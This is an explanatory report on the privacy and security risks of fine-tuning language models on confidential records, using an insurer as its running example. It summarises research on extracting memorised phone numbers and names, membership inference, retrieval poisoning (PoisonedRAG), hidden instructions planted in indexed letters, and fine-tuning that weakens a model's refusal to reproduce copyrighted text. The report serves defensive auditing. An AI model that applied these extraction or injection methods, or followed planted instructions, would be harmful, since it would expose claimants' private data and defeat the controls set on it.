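The manufacturer's reviewers can drop all tests for leaked, reconstructed or inferred training data. They still have to worry about tampering, because a wrong pressure setting in a manual could injure a mechanic. They should spend most of their time checking where the base model came from, who can edit the manuals, and whether the model's answers match the manuals. The insurer's reviewers must check all of this and also find out what the model reveals to each group of employees. A single checklist for both would waste the manufacturer's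 time or miss the insurer's largest risk.

The team then ranks the remaining threats by likelihood and harm. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering factors such as how many people could carry out an attack, what they would gain and whether they would be caught. Many repair shops send in invoices, and a shop gains money every time the model overestimates a fair price, so poisoned invoices are a more serious threat than an attack that only a specialist could carry out and nobody would profit from.

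### Laboratory attacks and real attackers

Critics of long threat catalogues object that they draw effort towards attacks that criminals rarely use. Many laboratory attacks depend on computing gradients, which means working out mathematically how small changes to an input would change a model's output. Apruzzese and others wrote a paper whose title begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients". Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both that paper and NIST's taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues cite the paper when they say that studies of real-world weaknesses favour looking at the whole system, including software, networks and storage. Lai and Spring take a similar view.

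Researchers have studied these attacks far more often than anyone has documented them in use. Vassilev and colleagues mention more than 11,000 research papers on attacks and defences from 2021 to July 2024. More than a year later, ATLAS had 33 case studies, and some of those describe demonstrations by researchers. In one, they disguised a doctored model as a popular one on a public site. But the comparison doesn't measure how often attacks happen, because a company may not notice an attack on its model, and may not publish it if it does.

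The OWASP AI Exchange also gives the critics some support. Its page on generative AI describes model inversion and membership inference as "typically low to zero risks" for such models, although its own decision tree includes inversion, and sometimes membership inference, among the risks for organisations with sensitive training data to consider. The same page lists the disclosure of sensitive data in answers as a separate risk that is more likely with generative AI, so the low rating doesn't mean that generative models don't leak. A team might therefore give elaborate reconstruction attacks a low priority, but it has no reason to skip testing whether the model reveals confidential text when asked in plain language.

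This distinction is also the best reply to the critics. Their objection is strong against attacks that require the weights, a specialist and a great deal of computing, but weak against a clerk who asks about back injuries or a repair shop that words its invoices cleverly, because neither has to compute anything. The public corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 by talking to it, and the NCSC uses the case as its example of a poisoning attack.

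Attackers may also need less skill than before. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated attacks in which one model writes prompts, the target answers them, and another model judges whether the attack worked. The attacker only needs to be able to query the target. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds techniques that target or use AI, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. Although the Mexican case was not an attack on a model, it shows that attackers now use AI in real break-ins, so it is risky to assume that only researchers will use the harder techniques.

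Another reply is that a catalogue helps people notice risks and describe them in the same way. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". This is one firm's experience, and a team can work through ATLAS just as mindlessly. The catalogue works better as a source of ideas once the decision tree has shortened the list, and its maturity labels can help the team decide what to test first. Keeping only "realized" techniques would be too narrow, because a clerk who reads a leaked medical report leaves little evidence for a case study.

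The OWASP AI Exchange says that most of the controls it recommends are familiar ones, "unless you are training your own model". An organisation that fine-tunes falls under this exception, but ordinary controls still address many of its risks. For the insurer, they cover leaks from the engineers' systems, tampering with files and theft of the weights. They protect much less against misleading text from people who are entitled to send it, hidden behaviour in a base model that is unchanged since its publisher released it, and answers that reveal confidential information to employees who are entitled to ask. The insurer's team should begin its model-specific tests with these three risks.

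## The view that confidential data should stay out of the weights

Testers can estimate how often the insurer's model will show a medical report to a clerk who should not see it. Supporters of this view would instead leave the report out of training, so that no question could extract it from the weights. They would keep it in a document store that checks each reader's permissions, and give the model a passage only when the person asking is allowed to read it.

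### Weights have no permissions

Access control works file by file, but fine-tuning adjusts one shared set of weights. No group of weights corresponds to a particular claim file, so the file's list of permitted readers can't be attached to any part of the model.

AWS warns in *Implement effective data authorization mechanisms to secure your data* that training data "can be returned to whomever has access to query the model". An earlier article in its security series, *Securing generative AI*, gives the example of a company that trains a model on websites about skydiving and scuba diving. If somebody asks for the best places to dive near Los Angeles, the answer may mix the two sports, and the company can't restrict the model to what it learned from the skydiving sites. Instructions can steer the answer, but AWS tells customers not to rely on them for access control.

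Filters on the model's answers have a similar weakness. AWS says its own filters can remove personal data but do not adjust for who is asking. A filter strict enough for the motor-claims clerk would therefore hide diagnoses from the injury adjuster, who needs them. In *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025), FS-ISAC describes finer controls that check whether the user may see each item in an answer. It concedes that these controls are complex and need custom software. Such a control would have to trace a sentence about a warehouse worker's crushed vertebrae to one claim file, even if the answer gave no name or file number.

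FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about security threats, advises them not to use sensitive data to train "a model designed for users without access". Neither FS-ISAC nor AWS rules out training on confidential data altogether. FS-ISAC lists ways to do it more safely, such as isolating each client's data, and AWS treats generative AI security as an extension of existing practice.

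Without permissions, nothing inside the model stops a leak, but leaks may still be rare, because a model memorises only part of its training data. If attackers could recover almost nothing from the insurer's model, the insurer's managers might reasonably accept the risk, though they would need good measurements to know how much attackers could recover.

### Removing one record

If the insurer has to erase a claimant's file, an administrator can delete it from the claims system in minutes. AWS knows of only one way to remove the file from the model, which is to retrain the model without it. The team must find every dataset that includes the file and every checkpoint, adapter and merged model that came from those datasets. After retraining and testing, the team must destroy the old versions, including backups.

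Even finding the file can be hard. FS-ISAC points out that firms must be able to trace where they have used a customer's data, which is harder with free text than with database entries unless someone has tagged the text with the customer's name. The claimant may also appear as a witness in another person's file.

Corrections cause the same problem as deletions. If a hospital withdraws a mistaken diagnosis, the insurer can replace it in its claims system but not in the model's weights. AWS therefore advises against fine-tuning on data that changes often or that the organisation may have to delete, and urges particular caution with personal data.

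*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to delete data with less computing. The training data is split into parts and a separate model is trained on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one model. The insurer could divide its 50,000 claim files equally among ten adapters. If one claimant in a thousand asked for erasure each year, it would receive about 50 requests, or roughly four a month. Four random files would fall in three or four of the ten parts on average, so a monthly update would retrain about a third of the adapters. This saves a good deal of computing, but each adapter is trained on less data, and the insurer needs a way to combine ten answers into one.

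Other methods adjust the finished weights to make a model "forget" a record. They are quicker, but harder to verify, because no set of test questions can rule out a leak.

### Who may use a model trained on mixed files

AWS tells customers to control access to a fine-tuned model according to the classification of its training data. Applied strictly, this means the model takes the highest classification of anything in its training data, and only people entitled to read all of that data may use it. If *A*ᵢ is the set of people who may read record *i* of *n*, the permitted users are the intersection *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ.

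Suppose the insurer's legal department has 40 staff and its personnel department has 25. Neither may read the other's files, but both may read the staff handbook.

| Training data | Classification | Permitted users |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Internal | 65 |
| Handbook and legal files | Confidential | 40 |
| Handbook and personnel files | Highly confidential | 25 |
| All three | Highly confidential | 0 |

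Nobody may use the last model, even though every document in its training data has people who are allowed to read it. The rule is also very sensitive to mistakes. If somebody had misfiled a single disciplinary letter among the legal files, nobody would be allowed to use the second model either.

If each department has its own adapter, the application can check an employee's permissions at sign-in and load the right one. But if engineers later merged two of these adapters, as T-Tech merged its three specialist models, again no employee would be permitted to use the result.

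Critics can object that the rule treats one stray confidential letter among thousands of documents the same as an entire confidential archive. A team that had tested the model thoroughly might prefer to accept a small, measured risk. Supporters can reply that the company would not give a lawyer a key to the personnel archive just because she was unlikely to find anything of interest.

The rule may be too lenient in one respect. FS-ISAC warns that individually harmless pieces of data can become sensitive when a model connects them. Job titles, office locations and salary bands might together reveal what one person earns, so a model can warrant a higher classification than any document it learned from.

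### Retrieval under access control

Retrieval lets both departments share one model without sharing their files. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits each document into short passages and labels each passage with the groups that may read it.
2. A second model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The system stores the embeddings and labels in an index.
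3. An employee signs in, and the application looks up which groups they belong to.
4. The application converts the employee's question into an embedding and sends it to the index with a filter based on those groups.
5. The index returns the closest passages that match the filter.
6. The application gives those passages and the question to the model, which writes the answer.

AWS demonstrates the effect with an index that holds two secret keys, one belonging to a finance department and one to human resources. An unfiltered search for the key returned both, while the same search filtered for human resources returned only that department's key.

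The application sends the filter in its request to the index, not in the text that the model reads, so an employee who types "pretend that I work in finance" changes the question but not the filter. To check this, a reviewer can sign in as a member of each department, ask the same question and inspect the passages before they reach the model. The check does not require judging the model's behaviour.

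A filter has to remove confidential data before the model receives it. AWS advises teams to assume that users can trick a model into revealing all the text the application gives it. It describes a customer-service chatbot that looks up a customer's account record, which includes an internal fraud score. Removing the score before the model receives the record is safer than instructing the model to keep the score secret.

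A separate index for each department is simpler to protect, but AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* notes that executives need documents from several departments. One shared index with accurate labels can serve them, whereas a company that relied on adapters might have to train another adapter for each combination of permissions.

### How retrieval fails

The index is a copy, and its permissions can differ from those of the originals. If the legal department closes a file to most of its staff on Monday and the index updates on Friday, staff who lost access can still find the file through the index for four days. Labels can also be missing. In AWS's demonstration, the finance document had no group label, but it stayed hidden because the filter returned only passages marked "HR". A filter that excluded passages marked "Finance" would have returned it.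 Filters should list what a user may see, so that unlabelled documents are hidden by default.

The index also relies on the application to send the right filter, so an intruder who steals the application's password may be able to search with any filter or none. And if someone has left a sensitive folder open to all staff, the system will treat it as open, and employees who would never have come across the folder may get passages from it in answer to an ordinary question.

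Attackers can plant documents in the index as well as in training data. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) inserted five malicious texts per targeted question into a database of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. A repair shop might try this with invoices that mention the repairs the insurer's staff usually ask about. A planted letter can also contain hidden instructions for the model. Access control limits the damage to documents that the employee asking the question may read, but an executive may have access to documents from several departments.

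Embeddings don't hide the text they represent, either. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a passage from its embedding by guessing the text, computing the guess's embedding and correcting the guess repeatedly. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). Longer passages were harder, but the method also recovered full names from clinical notes. Theft of an index of medical reports is therefore a breach of the reports themselves, even if the thief gets only the embeddings. FS-ISAC accordingly recommends controlling access to embeddings.

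Even after a document is deleted from its source, its passages and embeddings may remain in the index, and copies of its text may survive in saved answers, logs and backups. If the insurer trains its next model on those logs, the text ends up in the weights after all.

These faults are serious but have familiar remedies. An administrator can correct a label or delete an index entry, and a reviewer can confirm the result with a search. Retrieval therefore suits data with strict permissions or frequent changes, as long as someone maintains the index as carefully as the original store.

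### What fine-tuning can do that retrieval cannot

Fine-tuning mainly changes how a model handles the facts that retrieval supplies. It can teach a model to write settlement letters in the insurer's style or to fill in a form with the right codes every time. It can also make a small model good enough at a narrow task to replace a larger one, which cuts the running cost and makes it easier to keep the model in-house.

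In direct comparisons, retrieval has worked better than further training for supplying facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on a text helped models somewhat with new information, but retrieval consistently helped more. The two methods can also complement each other. *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on questions about agriculture by more than six percentage points, and that retrieval added another five. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

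Keeping confidential data out of the weights has the greatest drawback when the useful knowledge is spread over thousands of files. An experienced investigator may recognise a suspicious combination of repairs because she has read 5,000 claims. Training a model on all 5,000 might teach it to find such a pattern, but a system that retrieves ten passages for each question gives the model little chance to do so. An insurer may therefore have to either do without this ability or train on the fraud files and restrict the model to its fraud investigators.

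A common compromise is to train on cleaned or synthetic data and retrieve confidential records only when they are needed. The insurer could invent 2,000 claims, write sample replies to them in the house style and train an adapter on the result. When an adjuster asks about a real claim, the application retrieves the file under her permissions and the adapted model writes the letter. The weights then hold the letter format but not the claimant's diagnosis, which stays in the claims system.

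Replacing confidential data with cleaned or synthetic data works only as well as the substitute. Cleaning can miss a name, and a model that generates synthetic claims from real ones may copy details from them, so the team still has to classify the result before training on it. Synthetic claims may also lack the oddities that make real ones difficult. FS-ISAC suggests synthetic data for early experiments but tells developers to consider real data for the production model, which would bring the confidential files back into training.

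### Does a model legally contain its training data?

If weights legally contain the records used to train them, duties to delete or protect those records may extend to the model. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, says that authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It regards a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain that data from it, whether by extracting it directly or by querying the model. Authorities must consider all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use. The insurer would therefore need evidence for any claim that its model contained no personal data. The Board adds that authorities may order an organisation to erase a model it developed unlawfully.

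Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians. According to HLC's summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that two OpenAI models contained song lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorisation counted as copying, even though the models stored the lyrics as probabilities and not as plain text. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that training data is difficult to remove but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The case is now before Munich's higher court.

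GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. Simmons & Simmons, in *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), report that GEMA used simple prompts naming a work's title, lyrics and style, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court treated recognisable songs in the output as evidence that the model had memorised them. Suno can still appeal.

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (Simkins, 2025) explains that the court found that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but that the weights encoded learned patterns and did not store the pictures. The model was therefore not an "infringing copy". The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially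 far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 10 November 2026. The German and English rulings may conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich case involved lyrics that the models reproduced, while the High Court found no memorisation in the model before it.

The EU's highest court may not soon decide whether training AI on copyrighted works is lawful. Its adviser Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considers that training involves copying protected works (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Cornelißen (2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*) reports that Szpunar thinks an exception for text and data mining usually permits it. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's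 articles.

These copyright cases do not decide what a confidentiality agreement means. But if a hospital's contract requires the insurer to delete "all copies" of its reports, the insurer can't safely assume that a court would exclude the weights from that phrase. The two sides can avoid a dispute by stating in the contract whether the insurer may train on the reports and, if so, what must happen to the checkpoints and adapters when the contract ends.

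## How much confidential data can be recovered from a fine-tuned model

Experiments on fine-tuned models have produced very different estimates of how much confidential data an attacker can recover. One team recovered a third of the phone numbers that appeared only once in a small model's training data. A second team fine-tuned the same model with different settings and recovered none of the contact details that appeared only once.

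### Why fine-tuning memorises more than pre-training

Pre-training, the large-scale training that produces a base model, goes through an enormous amount of text only a few times, so a single record usually has little effect on the weights. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often makes several passes through it, called epochs. Details also recur within the data. If a claimant's phone number appears in ten letters and an insurer fine-tunes a model on them for three epochs, the model processes the number thirty times.

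Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that a model first learns what its training records have in common and then, if training continues, what is specific to each. They trained models to predict each applicant's portal number from made-up job applications. When an easy rule connected the number to other details in the application, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could reduce their errors only by memorising each applicant's number. Similarly, a model trained on an insurer's letters can learn their format as a rule, but it can learn a claimant's phone number only by memorising it.

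Engineers commonly stop training when the model no longer improves on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' runs, memorisation kept rising until the model had made about ten times as many passes through the training data. Stopping early prevented much of it, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise ordinary text. The validation score is an average over all the text, so a few phone numbers barely affect it. Smaller datasets and higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) also increased memorisation.

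*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) recounts how researchers in 2019 planted canaries in training data and then extracted them from the model. Canaries are made-up secrets whose later appearance reveals a leak. By 2021, researchers had also extracted hundreds of memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, according to *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026).

### How researchers measure leakage

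Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a secret among all the values it might have had:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

Suppose the insurer plants a made-up six-digit claim number in its training data. The tester ranks all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the planted number comes first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9. If it comes 1,000th, the exposure is about 10, and if it comes in the middle of the list, the exposure is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need. Testers often rank the secret against a sample of decoys instead of every candidate, which lowers the highest possible score. A secret can also rank first and still be very unlikely to appear in an answer, because the model may assign a much higher probability to other text.

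Two rates measure the accuracy of a membership inference attack. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly identifies as training records. An attack that labels every record as training data has a true positive rate of 100% but is useless, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate at a low level, such as 1%, and report the true positive rate at that level.

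Extraction is the most direct measure, because the tester simply checks whether the secret appears in the output. Most chat systems choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If one answer contains the secret with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a 90% chance requires

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229.1

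or about 230 answers. An employee who asked ten times a day could collect that many in 23 working days. With *p* at 0.1%, it would take about 2,300 answers. A tester who asks each question once will therefore miss most of the secrets that a patient attacker could find. But if the system always chooses the most likely next word, the secret appears the first time or not at all.

### Phone numbers in the Enron emails

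*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, December 2025) tested whether models fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron would reproduce phone numbers from those emails. The training data mixed 2,000 emails containing phone numbers with 14,500 others. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. The researchers trained adapters on two small open-weight models for three epochs, then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and let it continue with its most likely words. An attempt succeeded only if every digit was right.

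Noor, Lyu and Jiang ran a similar test in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), using email addresses and phone numbers repeated up to 50 times. They also trained adapters for three epochs and gave the models the text preceding each secret. The table shows the percentage of secrets each team recovered from several of the models.

| Copies in training data | Enron: Llama-3.2-1B | Enron: Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 2026 test: Llama-3.2-1B | 2026 test: Gemma-2-2B | 2026 test: Gemma-3-1B |
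|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 37.6 | 60.8 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 94.4 | 16.4 | 46.9 | 0.0 |
| 10 | Not tested | Not tested | 64.4 | 88.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | Not tested | Not tested | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.7 |

Both experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, so the model can't explain why the recovery rate for details seen once was 33.5% in one and zero in the other. The training settings probably explain much of the gap. Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher and updated the weights after every 4 examples instead of every 64. The data may have contributed too. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the base models may already have learned some of the numbers. Some numbers may also have appeared in other emails in the training set, in which case the model saw them more than once.

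A further test by Noor and colleagues supports the first explanation. They trained the models again, this time choosing settings for each model according to how well it did its tasks. Gemma-3-1B then gave up about 30% of the secrets it had seen once, though this varied widely between runs, and 94% of those it had seen ten times. The engineers on a real project also choose settings for performance, so the higher figures may be closer to what a company would get. (Differential privacy reduced recovery to zero in all of Noor and colleagues' tests, but the models became less accurate.)

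The 0.0% recovery rate for Llama-3.2-1B is based on only 200 secrets in each of three training runs. If these count as 600 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or about 250 of the insurer's 50,000 claim files.

Tests on real medical records gave a less alarming result. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital and tried to recover people's names from the preceding text. Llama-3.2-1B, continuing the text with its most likely words, produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one afterwards. Gemma-3-12B, the largest model tested, produced 51 before and 40 afterwards, so fine-tuning cannot explain most of its correct answers. Szep and colleagues consider these counts roughly a lower bound, and more elaborate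 prompts recovered more.

One difference is that the names appeared in the records the hospital models read, but not in the follow-up plans they learned to write. In the test by Noor and colleagues, the secret itself was the answer to be learned. A reviewer should therefore ask the engineers which part of each training example the model learns to predict. An insurer that trains a model to reproduce entire claim files runs a greater risk than one that trains it to read a file and produce a repair code.

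Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they recovered it. In the other two experiments, the researchers repeated the whole example, including the text before the secret, whereas a name in hospital records recurs in many different sentences. This difference may explain why the finding seems to contradict the table. A claimant's phone number at the top of ten identical form letters is probably at greater risk than the same number in ten different letters.

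### Membership inference on full models and adapters

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, January 2026) introduced an attack that tests whether a text was in the training data by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. The attacker runs the text through both models and looks at the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next word is wrong. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning will usually have made the correct words in those places more likely, even though they still aren't the top prediction. The score is the total increase in the correct words' log-probabilities divided by the total decrease.

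The team used news articles to compare full fine-tuning with adapters. The table shows the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Suppose an attacker has copies of 10,000 claim letters and wants to know which 200 the insurer used to train a fraud model. At the rates for GPT-2 with full fine-tuning, the attack would identify 165 of the 200 and wrongly flag 98 others. With an adapter, it would identify 3 and still wrongly flag 98, so the attacker would learn almost nothing.

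Adapters do not always give this much protection. On a different set of news texts, the same attack identified 46.7% of the training records of a Llama-2 adapter. The Enron models were also adapters, and a third or more of the phone numbers they had been trained on once could still be recovered. Ilić and colleagues tested only one adapter configuration, and the difference between the two methods was smaller for larger models. Training for a single epoch does not prevent the attack either. It identified 54.1% of the training records of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL after one epoch and 90.2% after three.

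The attack needs the exact text of the record, the probability of each word, and access to the base model. If the base model is open-weight, a departing engineer who has copied the fine-tuned model's weights can easily get the last two, but a clerk who sees only the chat window can't.

A membership test can't replace an extraction test. Noor and colleagues checked whether a secret's membership score predicted whether they could extract it. When they compared a secret they had extracted with one they had not, the extracted secret had the higher score only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Exposure did better, at 69%, but would still mislead a team that used it to decide which records were safe.

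### Why an average score can hide leaks

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) looked at individual documents instead of averages. The study used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Maricato chose 500 training documents, 300 containing an email address and 200 containing a phone number. For each one, he gave the model the text just before the address or number, collected 32 answers and checked whether any contained it exactly.

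A match alone doesn't prove that the model memorised the document, because some addresses, such as a popular project's mailing list, are so common that a model may produce them after any text. Maricato therefore repeated each test with the preceding text from an unrelated document, and counted a leak only if the model gave the identifier after the original text but not after the unrelated text. By this standard, Pythia-6.9B leaked identifiers from 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.6% to 20.1%. For email addresses alone, this control reduced the rate from 26.7% to 21.3%, so omitting it would have overstated the leak by about a quarter.

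Code and similar files leaked at a rate of 35.8%, compared with 12.1% for prose. Larger models also leaked more, with the overall rate rising from 5.6% for a model with 410 million weights to 16.6% for one with 6.9 billion.

Maricato also tested whether repeated answers could separate training documents from others on average. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen document from the training set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the model's answers with the real continuation of each document gave about 0.57. A simple classifier that used only the words in the documents, without querying the model, reached 0.65. An auditor who saw only these figures might conclude that the model revealed almost nothing.

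A low average can conceal serious leaks. Suppose 17% of the training documents leak so clearly that they score higher than every outside document, while the other 83% are indistinguishable from outside documents. The AUC is then 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.59. That is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although roughly one document in six has leaked. The insurer's testers should therefore report how many documents of each type leaked, and which ones.

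Pythia learned these documents in pre-training, not fine-tuning, so 16.6% is not an estimate for the insurer's model. Fine-tuning with several passes over a small dataset could produce a higher rate. The cautious settings in Noor and colleagues' main experiment produced a much lower rate for secrets that appeared once. Duplication also matters here, because code is the most heavily duplicated material in the Pile. Still, the study shows that a model can reproduce individual identifiers even after training on a huge and varied collection.

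### Secrets from earlier training

Further training can also make it easier to extract what a model inherited from an earlier checkpoint. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) studied models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses, then partly lost the ability to repeat them after further training on unrelated text. The researchers prompted such a model to guess addresses, selected the 50 guesses to which it assigned the highest probability, and trained an adapter on them without checking whether they were right.

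On the medium-sized version of GPT-2, this raised the number of addresses they could recover from 42 to 63 out of 100. A matching model that had never seen the 100 pairs produced 13 correct addresses both with and without the same adapters. Those 13 were presumably guesses, since many company addresses are based on a person's name. The 21 additional addresses from the first model must have depended on what it had learned earlier, because the adapters didn't improve the second model's results. The gains on the other five models were between 6 and 17 addresses.

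The method worked much less well on random pairs, so it would probably recover few policy numbers. It also gave almost no improvement after the researchers had tried to remove the pairs from the model. Li and colleagues therefore don't show that fine-tuning can recover every secret in a model's training data.

The result gives the insurer another reason to repeat its leak tests whenever it trains a new model from the previous one, even if the new data contains nothing confidential. An engineer who has copied the weights could also do the extra fine-tuning deliberately.

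### Can the results extend to larger commercial models?

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used models with between one and seven billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Maricato found that more pre-training data can be extracted from larger models, but the evidence for fine-tuning data is mixed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size when they stopped training at the best validation score. In the hospital study, larger models produced more names even without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number in models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Nobody can safely predict from these results whether a model a hundred times larger would reveal more or less.

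Commercial models do memorise training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and got it to reproduce parts of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from OpenAI's own training data, and fine-tuning weakened the learned behaviour that normally stops a chatbot from reproducing them. This shows that a provider's interface does not prevent extraction, but it gives no extraction rate for the customer's own fine-tuning data, which the insurer needs.

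*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, but this claim is weaker than it looks. Cooper accepts that the models produced some long passages word for word, the longest about 460 words, but rejects the 85–90% figure. It counted matches as short as five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could have assembled many short matches from words in the prompt. The study also pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt and did not run the whole procedure on books the models had never seen.

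The insurer's testers could easily make the same mistakes. If a prompt mentions a warehouse accident and the answer includes "pain in the lower back", the match with a real medical report proves very little. But a 37-word minimum wouldn't help with a phone number or a diagnosis, because both are shorter than that. For short secrets, the testers need a comparison, such as Maricato's unrelated text or similar records that they kept out of training.

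### Attackers who lack the preceding text

In most of these extraction tests, the attacker already had the exact words that came before the secret. Some people could realistically have those words, such as an employee with a redacted copy of a report, or the recipient of a form letter, who knows how everyone else's copy begins. Maricato found that 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words, were enough for the model to start recovering the rest of some documents. With 16 tokens, it took about eight answers to recover most of what 32 answers would, but with 64 tokens a single answer was enough. Someone with the right letter template may therefore need only one question, which would look in a log like an employee's ordinary request for help with a letter.

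An attacker must also recognise which of the model's answers are correct. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the probability the model assigned to an answer was a good guide. In their Enron test, a correct phone number had a higher probability than an incorrect one about 91% of the time. An attacker who can't see the probabilities would need another way to check, such as calling the number.

Extraction is much harder without the right context. In Maricato's control test, the models produced the identifier after unrelated text for only about 6% of documents, and he attributes those cases to strings that the models produce in any context. The high rates in the Enron experiment therefore don't apply to someone who lacks that context and types "give me a claimant's phone number".

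A clerk who knows a claimant's name falls between these two cases. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes completing a known passage from recovering a detail by association, such as from its owner's name. Li and colleagues' starting figure of 42 addresses out of 100 is evidence that association can work, although the model that had never seen the pairs still got 13 right.

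Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran the closest test to the clerk's question. They gave real medical cases made-up patient identifiers and trained models to name the diagnosis from the case description. They then removed the description and measured how strongly the models still linked the identifier to the diagnosis. The link grew stronger as training continued, although each identifier occurred in only one training example. An insurer that trains a model to answer questions such as "What is this claimant's injury?" uses a similar format. Its testers should ask those questions with only the claimant's name and accident date, and compare the answers with those for claimants whose files they kept out of training.

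## Which defences prevent recovery of training data

Leaving a field out of the training data is the easiest defence and, for that field, the most reliable. A model that produces repair codes from repair estimates does not need the claimant's phone number. If the insurer deletes the phone column before training, nobody can extract it from the weights. The same number may still appear in an adjuster's notes, though, and some confidential details have to stay because the task requires them. Protecting those details takes more work or is less reliable.

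### Removing names and numbers

Scrubbing software looks for personal details in free text and replaces them with placeholders such as "PERSON". Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, ran Microsoft's scrubbing tool, Presidio, over medical and legal conversations before fine-tuning models on them. Email addresses were easy to detect, but the tool missed nearly half the mentions of places. It also masked medication quantities that looked like dates of birth.

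Scrubbing made the models' general writing only slightly worse. But when a task required them to use a personal detail the user had supplied, they left placeholders in 36% of the medical answers and 15% of the legal ones. A model with this fault might begin the insurer's letters with "Dear PERSON" instead of the customer's name.

Even perfect scrubbing leaves facts that aren't names or numbers. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned two models on 5,000 synthetic patient records and 100 planted ones. Each planted record contained a made-up drug name, and some appeared 64 times. Models trained on the scrubbed records still predicted the made-up drugs about as confidently as models trained on the originals. The scrubber had removed the patients' names, so this doesn't mean that the models could still link a drug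 to a named patient. But a rare detail can identify someone without a name. For example, neighbours could recognise the only warehouse worker in a small town with crushed vertebrae.

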